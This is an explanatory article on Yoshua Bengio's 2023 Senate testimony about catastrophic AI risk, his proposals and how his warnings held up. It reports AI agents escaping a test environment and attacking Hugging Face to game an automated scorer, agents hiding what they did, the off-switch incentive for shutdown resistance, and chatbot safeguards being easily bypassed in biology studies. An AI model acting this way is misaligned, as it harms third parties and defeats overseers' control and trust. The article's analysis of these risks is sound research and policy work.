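# Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony on catastrophic AI risk

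## What was the hearing, and what brought Bengio to it?

On 25 July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern artificial intelligence, told a subcommittee of the United States Senate that AI could soon threaten democracy, national security and human control over the future. He thought AI might match people at most mental work within a few years, and he asked for licences, international agreements and large public spending on safety research. Less than a year earlier, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he had thought such dangers were far off.

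### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law called its hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers two and a quarter hours, with five senators present.

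The hearing was part of a series. Blumenthal had opened the previous one with a computer imitation of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already appeared before the senators. Witnesses had also told them that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, should not cover AI, and Blumenthal and Hawley had turned that advice into a bill. At this hearing, Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

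The two senators wanted legislation for somewhat different reasons. Blumenthal said he kept hearing the word "scary" from constituents, and he talked about machines that resist being turned off. He favoured a new agency that would also fund research into defences. Hawley feared that two or three corporations would control the technology, and he spent much of his time asking about Google's stake in one witness's company and the low wages of Kenyan workers who had screened material for ChatGPT.

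That witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who focused on the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons. The third witness, Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had spent most of a decade working on how to control machines more capable than their makers. Bengio's testimony covered both subjects. All three wanted regulation, and the panel included no sceptic. They added to one another's answers and seldom disagreed, so the hearing is good evidence of what Bengio thought but did little to test his views against opposition.

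Bengio gave the senators his views in a written statement, an oral statement and answers to questions, which don't match exactly. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) sets out the full argument in about fourteen pages of the printed record, and he thanked twenty colleagues for their comments on it. The oral statement, which he gave under oath, is roughly 600 words long. He then answered questions in seven-minute rounds and gave opinions that appear in neither statement, such as that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI (a system acting harmfully outside human control) "by maybe a factor of 100". Some of the differences matter. For example, Bengio asked only aloud that the world spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable, while his written comparison was with the space programme and nuclear technology.

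### Deep learning and its critic

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task without writing instructions for it. Programmers build an artificial neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with many layers (hence "deep") of adjustable numbers called parameters. They feed it examples, measure how wrong each output is, and use an algorithm to adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can recognise a face or continue a sentence, but nobody can easily work out the rules it follows from the finished numbers. Russell told the senators that engineers used to understand the inner workings of the AI systems they built, but that those of present systems, which have billions or trillions of parameters, remain "a mystery".

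Bengio took up neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s, finished a doctorate at McGill University in 1991 and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. By the mid-2000s, according to Scientific American's *The Rise of AI* (2016), scientists had almost given up on the dream of machines with human-level intelligence. Deep learning later came to dominate the field, and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He also founded Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, and his work on "attention", a method that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, contributed to the design behind ChatGPT.

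The warning came from someone who understood the technology and was casting doubt on his own life's work. That deserves some weight, though less than the title "godfather of AI", which Blumenthal mentioned, might suggest. Building neural networks is a different skill from forecasting what future machines and societies will do. Bengio himself wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that estimating the risk takes expertise in several fields besides AI. LeCun, who won the same prize for the same body of work, had argued publicly that people dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

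Several terms recur throughout the testimony. Human-level AI matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks, and superhuman AI clearly surpasses them. Alignment is whether a system acts as its designers and operators intend. Bengio compared the difficulty of alignment to that of writing contracts. No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can follow the letter and ignore the spirit, and anyone who sets a goal for an AI system faces the same problem. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm, means that a system pursues its goals against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop it.

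### What Bengio thought before ChatGPT

Bengio had worked on the social effects of AI for years. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, led a working group on responsible AI for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, and co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. He also directed part of his research towards what he calls "AI for good", in areas such as infectious disease and climate change where he thought private investment fell short. In those years he campaigned against harms including race and gender discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power.

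In 2016, at least, Bengio was dismissive of the idea that machines could escape control. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways, and joked that the field deserved the name "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about job losses and about misuse, such as bad military uses and manipulative advertising.

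By 2019 Bengio's views had shifted somewhat. He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns of the danger to humanity if people lose control of superhuman AI. That October he joined a long argument on Facebook, which The Next Web covered in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). The text is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the machine off, and the machine can press a button that disables that person. The mathematically optimal plan includes pressing the button, even if the machine has no survival instinct. LeCun replied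 that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine like that without safeguards.

Bengio took a middle position. He wrote that people might not be able to solve the alignment problem for sure, though it seemed reasonable to think they would. He thought AI systems clever enough to foil human safeguards were possible, but "probably not in the near future". He also worried about how anyone could guarantee that no single person, out of stupidity or greed for power, would let a dangerous AI loose.

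Early in 2022, Bengio replied in *Superintelligence* to a newspaper article that had irritated him by giving confident dates for the arrival of superintelligence. He wrote that nobody had a scientific basis for such dates, that AI smarter than people was certainly possible, and that governments should start regulating right away precisely because the speed of progress was unknown. Two large parts of his 2023 testimony therefore predated ChatGPT. The new parts were his view that the danger was near and the priority he gave it.

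### From ChatGPT to the Senate

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. His August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Within a month or two, he wrote, he had grown more and more impressed, and he came to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, reasoned visibly better, although he suspected that its underlying design had changed little and that OpenAI had mainly used more computation and more or better data.

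Bengio's own research also contributed to his change of mind. He had spent over two years on a new way to train networks that might give them deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he regarded as the main thing AI still lacked. If scale alone had already produced the intuitive side of intelligence, and his research might produce the deliberate side, his old forecasts no longer made sense. Absorbing this took him all winter and much of the spring, according to TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

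Bengio's first public step was to sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, and Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's notice *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

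Bengio's April post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that a year earlier he probably would not have signed. The post is much milder than the testimony. He thought both the short-term and long-term risks were worth studying, but he still mainly feared what malicious or careless people would do with the tools. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future.

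Loss of control had moved to the centre by 22 May, when he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023). The argument goes in numbered steps:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally overtake people, because it can copy itself and pool what all the copies learn.
3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
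4. Such a system is "potentially rogue" unless its goals strictly include human well-being, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

As Bengio himself pointed out, the conclusion is only that someone *could* build a rogue AI. The argument is much less secure when it moves from there to a forecast, which required him to also assume that a few people would want mass destruction, or that competing armies and companies would accept too much risk.

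That same month, he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the publication Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories.

The FAQ on catastrophic risks followed on 24 June. Bengio wrote it as a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried, and he had recently been the sceptic. The questioner objects at one point that nobody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. The reply begins: "I used to think exactly like this". He also split the risk into parts that experts could estimate separately:

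P(catastrophe) ≈ P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P_B is the probability that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P_C is the probability that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the probability that existing defences hold. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. If all four probabilities are one half, the result is about 19 per cent. If P_A is one tenth and the others stay at one half, the result is below 4 per cent.

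Bengio asked readers to supply the values, so the formula cannot show that the danger is large, but it does require sceptics to say which number is too high. It is also only approximate, as Bengio said. It treats B and C as independent, although easy access to powerful systems would make both more likely.

### Surprise and motivated reasoning

In his written testimony a month later, Bengio gave the senators one reason for his change of mind. Combining a familiar method with far more data and computation had produced a jump in capability that caught him off guard, and he called it "unexpected and concerning". He did not discuss his own motives.

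He began to do so within weeks. In the August post he recalled that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually in 2019 and had gone on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". People want to believe that their work is good, he wrote, and they reach for reassuring arguments when something suggests otherwise. (He also complained about a BBC headline that had him feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.)

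Bengio put it far more bluntly in October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and that he had "minimized" the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. ChatGPT is the turning point in both accounts, but he presented it to the senators as new evidence and described it in the letter as the moment when "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

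Both accounts may well be true. Bengio's confession is decent evidence of how he now sees his past, because people rarely invent unflattering motives for themselves, but it doesn't prove that the motive caused the belief. AI systems were poor in 2016, and a researcher with nothing at stake could have reached the same view. Until about the end of 2022, the evidence and his self-interest both favored that view, so nobody, including Bengio, can now separate their effects.

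He also seems to remember his past self a little more harshly than the record supports. In August 2023 he wrote that it had "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous, yet in 2019 he had publicly asked how to keep a single person from unleashing dangerous AI. His descriptions of his old forecast differ too, from 20 to 100 years in the June FAQ to "decades to centuries" in August.

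Bengio wrote the 2026 letter to persuade its readers to quit their jobs, and a story about a researcher who fooled himself and then stopped helps make that case. Motivated reasoning can also lead people to overstate risks as well as dismiss them. He acknowledged in August 2023 that biases were most likely still affecting his thinking, and by the time of the letter he had a new stake in the matter because LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI, was looking for recruits.

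## What dangers did Bengio describe, and how have the warnings held up?

### Timelines

Bengio had previously estimated that human-level AI was a few decades to a century away. In his written testimony, he shortened that to between a few years and a couple of decades. The short end, "say within 5 years", worried him most because he expected scientists, regulators and international bodies to need much longer than that to prepare. He gave no probability for that timeline, but later in the document he made a bolder claim about more capable AI, writing of "a significant probability" that superhuman AI was just a few years away.

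Bengio (2023) was more specific nine days after the hearing, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, which advised a US government committee on AI. He expected misuse to directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. He thought loss of control might come "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The three-year period for misuse ended in August 2026, and the five-year period for loss of control ends in August 2028.

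Bengio told the senators that Hinton and LeCun shared his new range for human-level AI, but he gave no reference for this, and LeCun's later remarks only partly fit the claim. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported LeCun's view that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are a dead end. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Those remarks came three years after the hearing and are compatible with human-level AI in twenty years, so LeCun may well have accepted the long end of the range in 2023. They don't support the worry that it could arrive in five. A senator could easily have concluded that all three prizewinners agreed about the urgency.

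Bengio also made a more testable claim, that AI still lacked parts of reasoning and a breakthrough on them could be close. He wrote that LeCun agreed that parts were missing, while Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

That judgment has held up well. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, fourteen months after the hearing. Bengio explains the method in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026. Developers train the model on problems with checkable answers, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model learns to write a private "chain of thought" that helps it reach the right answers. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, so Hinton's guess that the ingredients were already known also looks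 right.

By October 2026, even LeCun, who held that current AI only replays knowledge people already have, made an exception for mathematics and software. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on several biological design and laboratory-automation tasks. All this is strong evidence against the old forecast of decades to a century. It doesn't settle whether AI now matches people on *most* cognitive tasks, because there is no agreed list of those tasks and high test scores can overstate how useful a system is in practice.

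### Goals, competence and contracts

Bengio's argument that capable AI could be dangerous starts from the premise that engineers can make a system better at achieving its goals without improving the goals themselves. He compared this to outsourcing, where Company A writes a contract setting out what it wants and Company B supplies the skill to deliver it. A more skilful Company B helps only if the contract describes what Company A really wants.

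Anyone who controls the instructions can therefore give a capable system a bad goal. Asking for disinformation instead of a report summary takes one sentence and no expertise. Bengio also mentioned AutoGPT, a 2023 program that turned a question-answering model into an AI agent acting on the internet with no human in the loop.

The other consequence affects people who mean well, because their instructions to an AI system, like every contract, leave gaps. Bengio linked this problem to the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. A contractor may exploit the gaps even while understanding what the client meant, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI system better behaved.

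The comparison has limits. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict of interest with its owner, whereas an employee might. Misalignment arises only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. That makes the machine look safer than the contractor. But incomplete contracts work tolerably well among people because courts, reputations and the hope of future business restrain the contractor, and it is hard to say what would restrain a superhuman machine.

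Bengio said misalignment was already visible in chatbots that insult users and in face-recognition systems that perform worse on Black people. The face-recognition example makes his own distinction less clear. A system that fails to recognise some faces is at least partly incompetent, and making it more capable could fix the problem, whereas in the dangerous case extra capability makes things worse.

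He set out three scenarios that worried him:

- **Intentional harm.** A person uses AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or a computer virus, or to run a disinformation campaign. Bengio thought this was already possible in 2023 and that better systems would put it within reach of many more people.
- **Unintended harm.** An AI tool fails in rare circumstances or has a hidden bias. His examples ran from loan algorithms that discriminate against people of colour to a subtly misaligned military system whose human operators trust its advice during a nuclear alert.
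- **Loss of control.** A system's goal includes or implies staying in operation, and a conflict follows when people try to turn it off.

To explain how software could do physical damage, Bengio asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He asked whether it would be impossible for the AI to copy itself onto other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to carry out tasks, and wrote that strong guarantees against such actions were hard to get. It is fair to demand these guarantees from anyone about to build such an AI, but the difficulty of providing them doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

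### Would a machine resist being switched off?

The loss-of-control scenario rests on the same reasoning as Russell's coffee-fetching machine, and a small example shows the arithmetic. Take a machine whose only goal is a task worth 10 points, and suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If it can disable the switch at a cost of 1 point, it is certain to finish and scores 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that picks the highest average score will disable the switch. (With a shutdown risk below 10 per cent, disabling the switch would cost more than it gains.)

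Bengio told the senators that this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science". He cited, among other works, a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues. They show that a machine which takes its goal for granted generally has an incentive to disable its off switch, but their main result is a way to remove that incentive.

Suppose a machine aims to do what is good for a particular human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, who knows which. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

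| Choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting wins because the human's decision carries information that the machine lacks. In general, if U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is:

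Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the machine's uncertainty. If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. This holds even when the machine is fairly confident. For example, if the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10, acting at once averages 7 and waiting averages 9.

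The result requires the strong assumptions that the machine values only what the human values, that waiting has no downside, and that the human is well informed and nearly rational. If the human in the 90 per cent case makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting averages 9 − 11e, so once e exceeds about 18 per cent the machine does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also assume that the human's choice is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn from other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

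A machine that is too unsure of what people want, though, is no use to them. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), generalises the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and calls some of the original assumptions about both "typically not realistic".

The shutdown argument is therefore sound for machines that pursue a fixed goal with confidence, and Bengio should have told the senators that it depends on the design. Developers train today's models rather than writing down a goal and a table of probabilities, and in his September 2026 post Bengio tied the argument to that training. Reinforcement learning produces systems that behave as if they were pursuing whatever training rewarded, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal. He added that models first learn by imitating human writing, which is full of self-preservation. This is a second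 way the same behaviour can arise, and he had not described it to the senators.

### Does AI help novices misuse biology?

Bengio told the senators that non-experts had got GPT-4 to give advice on designing "pandemic-grade pathogens". His source, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked several chatbots for help with the steps towards causing a pandemic. The chatbots' safeguards were easy to get around, and the groups obtained a good deal of relevant information.

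This was thin evidence for such a large claim. Soice and colleagues say the study was a qualitative classroom exercise with no detailed records. It had no comparison group using only a search engine, and nobody did any laboratory work. The chatbots mostly pointed to published knowledge about known viruses, so Bengio's word "designing" overstates what happened. Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots could not yet show non-experts how to reliably cause a pandemic.

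Better studies came later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

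The AI group got further through the intermediate steps and did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it makes a very large one unlikely.

Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect. They had some reason to expect one, because an OpenAI model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

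The results for work at a computer are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from them as they could have. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

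One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no text can teach. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they went through the transcripts of the 2025 trial for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the reassuring laboratory result may be out of date.

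A newer trial does little to settle the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, concludes that neither Reflection's model nor a rival materially helps novices plan a biological weapon. But the trial was very small and involved no laboratory work. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show that neither helps.

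Bengio was right about where AI was heading in biology but too quick to treat the capability as already present. His one-to-three-year forecast looks better in cybersecurity. In an early 2026 interview with the publication Transformer, he pointed to late 2025 cyberattacks that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and were allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

### The July 2026 incident

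In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and carried out a coordinated cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test with some problems that may have been impossible, and they attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. This closely resembles Bengio's example of a contractor who keeps to the letter of an agreement. The attack also shows that a leading company can lose track for days of what its systems are doing. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning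 and collaboration* (2026), three researchers using material from OpenAI identified about 700 agents that took part.

The incident still falls well short of Bengio's worst case, and humanity did not come close to losing control of its future. The agents were reportedly motivated by a test score, and survival was not a prominent motive. They were not superhuman across most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it uses in its public products. People worked out what had happened, and the company publicly claimed responsibility within two weeks.

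METR had documented 44 other incidents by May 2026, according to The Decoder, in which agents inside leading AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to hide what they had done. It is hard to tell from this count how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks went normally. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the year's cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot. Both descriptions seem fair if "preview" means a small-scale version of the problem and not proof that the large one is coming.

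### The objections

LeCun draws the opposite lesson from the incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable" and came from poor oversight and badly designed containment. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. In Seoul he argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

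He is probably right that better engineering would have stopped the July attack. But a system that does what its instructions reward, and breaks into another company along the way, is a clear example of the alignment problem, so his description supports Bengio's diagnosis more than it refutes it. The weakness of current systems also doesn't answer a warning about superhuman ones. The main disagreement is about whether people can keep fixing faults as they appear. LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time for repairs, as happened with aircraft. Bengio told the senators that people tend to close loopholes only after something has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there may be only a few chances to get alignment right. The July incident can't settle this disagreement, because people survived it and could learn from it.

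Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto a month before the hearing. She has objected that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely have the common sense to understand what people meant by their instructions. Bengio's contract analogy is a reply to this, since a contractor can understand what the client meant and still ignore it. The July incident supports him on this narrow point. The agents reasoned that the scorer might reject their answers as illegitimate and put most of their effort into making them look legitimate.

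Other critics object that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, made this argument in reply to the pause letter of March 2023. Bengio did not dismiss those harms in his testimony. He had campaigned against discrimination, he put biased loan algorithms in his second scenario, and he asked for rules covering "all current and anticipated risks". He also treated a biased algorithm and a rogue AI as results of the same failure to make systems do what people intend. Still, he gave present harms a few sentences and superhuman AI several pages, and he did not explain how governments should divide limited money and attention between the two.

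## What did Bengio ask governments to do?

### The four factors

In his written testimony, Bengio organised his proposals around four conditions that determine how much harm an AI system can do. He called them "choke points", because tightening any of them should make a disaster less likely. To tell them apart with an invented example, suppose a company trains an AI agent to design viruses that carry healthy genes into patients' cells.

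Access means who can use or alter the system, and what rules they must follow. A terrorist is much less likely to get use of the system if only forty vetted scientists have access than if anyone can download it. Bengio pointed out that very few people are allowed to fly passenger jets or hold a national security clearance.

Misalignment could cause trouble even among those forty scientists. If the company rewards the agent for viruses that enter human cells efficiently, the agent may design one that also spreads from person to person, because nobody ruled that out.

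An AI system's raw intellectual power depends on its algorithms, its compute and the data it learns from. A weak agent would mostly design viruses that don't work, while a strong one could plan around obstacles.

Scope of actions means what the system can do in the world and how well society can stop it. An agent that only displays designs on a screen is less dangerous than one that can order DNA and pay a laboratory to assemble it. The danger is lower if the DNA supplier checks its orders.

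This is useful for policy because a government can fail on one factor and still reduce the risk through the others. But the factors affect one another. An agent that reliably obeys its operator is more dangerous if the operator is a terrorist, so better alignment can't replace control over access. A very capable agent might also widen its own scope by persuading a technician to run an experiment for it.

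### Three programmes

Bengio wanted governments to start three large programmes at once. One was national and international regulation, with independent audits and more scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face. International bodies would set minimum standards, national regulators would enforce them, and countries would use trade barriers to pressure those that refused. He also called for a treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

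He wanted governments to be able to update these rules quickly as the technology changed. His model was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which sets broad objectives and leaves regulators to fill in and revise the details. This makes sense for a technology that surprised even him, although it requires legislators to authorize detailed rules before regulators have written them.

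The second programme was research on AI safety and governance, with results open to everyone.

Bengio's third request was for research on countermeasures, the defences society would need if regulation failed. He proposed a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight and ideally run by non-profits outside government. He thought a network would work better than one central laboratory because independent groups would try different ideas and the loss of one country would not end the effort.

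The testimony is vague about what these laboratories would build. Bengio (2023) gave a fuller answer that September in his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He warned of AI "trolls" that study individual voters to sway them, and of cyberattacks with millions of computer viruses coordinated in ways no human team could manage. He argued that the logical defence against an enemy smarter than people is AI that is also smarter than people, and he called this defence humanity's "Plan B".

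### The twelve measures

The written testimony also lists twelve specific measures. Bengio linked the list to the four factors but did not sort the measures by factor, and several could go in more than one row of this table.

| Factor | Measures |
|---|---|
| Access | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; limits on who can obtain the source code and trained models of the most advanced systems; partly automated screening of users' requests for dangerous ones |
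| Misalignment | Documented safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards; strict rules or bans on advanced systems whose training may give them goals of their own |
| Raw intellectual power | Ethics boards for research that could rapidly advance AI; registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of compute; records of the size and range of training data |
| Scope of actions | Limits on what highly capable systems can do, for example on the internet; labels on AI-generated content; social media and email accounts tied to a person who has shown ID; controls on biotechnology companies' sensitive data and new organisms |

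Some of these requests are modest. Registration, for instance, only tells the government that a system exists. Bengio gave no figure for the compute threshold, but he explained the reasoning that December in a statement to a Senate forum, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023). He pointed out that nobody knows exactly what an advanced system will be able to do before it exists, so regulators need something they can measure in advance, and that the most capable systems had all needed very large amounts of training. He also said the threshold would have to change as AI became more efficient.

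The rule on training methods is the most drastic. Bengio said methods such as reinforcement learning might need strict rules or a ban until there was "clear evidence" of safety. Companies were already using reinforcement learning in 2023 to make chatbots more helpful, and they later used it to train reasoning models such as o1. A ban could therefore have stopped much of the progress he was warning about, along with its benefits. He limited the proposal to "highly advanced" systems but never said whether GPT-4 was one, and no senator asked about it.

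His call to ban powerful systems that are not "convincingly safe" has the same problem. He also wrote that no advanced system of the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control, so the ban could have covered every leading model on the market or none of them, depending on what counts as powerful. The December statement more clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that a potentially dangerous system is safe, as with a new drug. Bengio also wanted such systems to have an off switch that a regulator could trigger.

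### The written and spoken versions

Bengio's requests were milder in his opening statement than in his written testimony. In writing, he proposed using criminal law to restrict or prohibit the development and deployment of AI with dangerous capabilities. In his opening statement, he asked only for rules that "restrict AI systems with unacceptable levels of risk", and he did not mention bans or criminal law.

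He probably hadn't changed his mind. He wrote of "restricting or prohibiting" such systems in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a summary he published on his blog the day of the hearing. The simplest explanation is that he was cutting fourteen pages down to a few minutes. Still, anyone who only watched the hearing would have missed how far his proposals went.

Bengio asked for more on funding and timing when he spoke than he had in his written testimony. He called for urgent work on all three programmes, "preferably in the coming months", whereas he had written that the main efforts would take several years. He had also written of a project on the scale of the space programme, which would be very large but limited. When he spoke, he asked for funding to match spending on capabilities, so the cost would rise whenever companies invested more.

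According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Russell said that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build human-level AI. Matching that alone would cost about $120 billion a year. He argued that no government agency could keep up, and he preferred to put the burden on companies by forcing them to withdraw any system that breaks certain rules until they can show it won't do so again.

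Bengio did not expect governments to pay for everything. When Hawley asked what Congress should do first, he suggested both incentives for companies and direct funding for non-profits. He also counted hardware security, cybersecurity and national security work as safety spending. This broad definition would make equal spending easier to reach, but companies could also more easily fake it by counting money that most of them already spend on cybersecurity.

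### What came out in questioning

In his answers, Bengio added several proposals. The most important was a single US agency for AI. He argued that ten agencies could each do useful work, but that the country needed one voice when dealing with other countries. He also said Congress couldn't write every necessary rule into law because nobody yet knew what rules would be needed in two or three years. Russell also wanted an agency. Amodei said he didn't mind whether Congress created one or extended the powers of existing bodies, as long as it acted fast.

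Bengio agreed that companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. He wanted the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" with AI to be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

He now also gave reasons for two of the twelve measures. He said that requiring people to prove their identity before opening a social media account might sound drastic, but banks already do this. No platform would do it alone, because the extra trouble would put off new users, but he thought the companies would welcome a rule that applied to all of them. He didn't discuss what would happen to people who need anonymity, such as dissidents or victims of abuse. His reason for ethics boards was that, although universities can't afford to train the largest models, a rich bad actor could turn code they had published into something dangerous.

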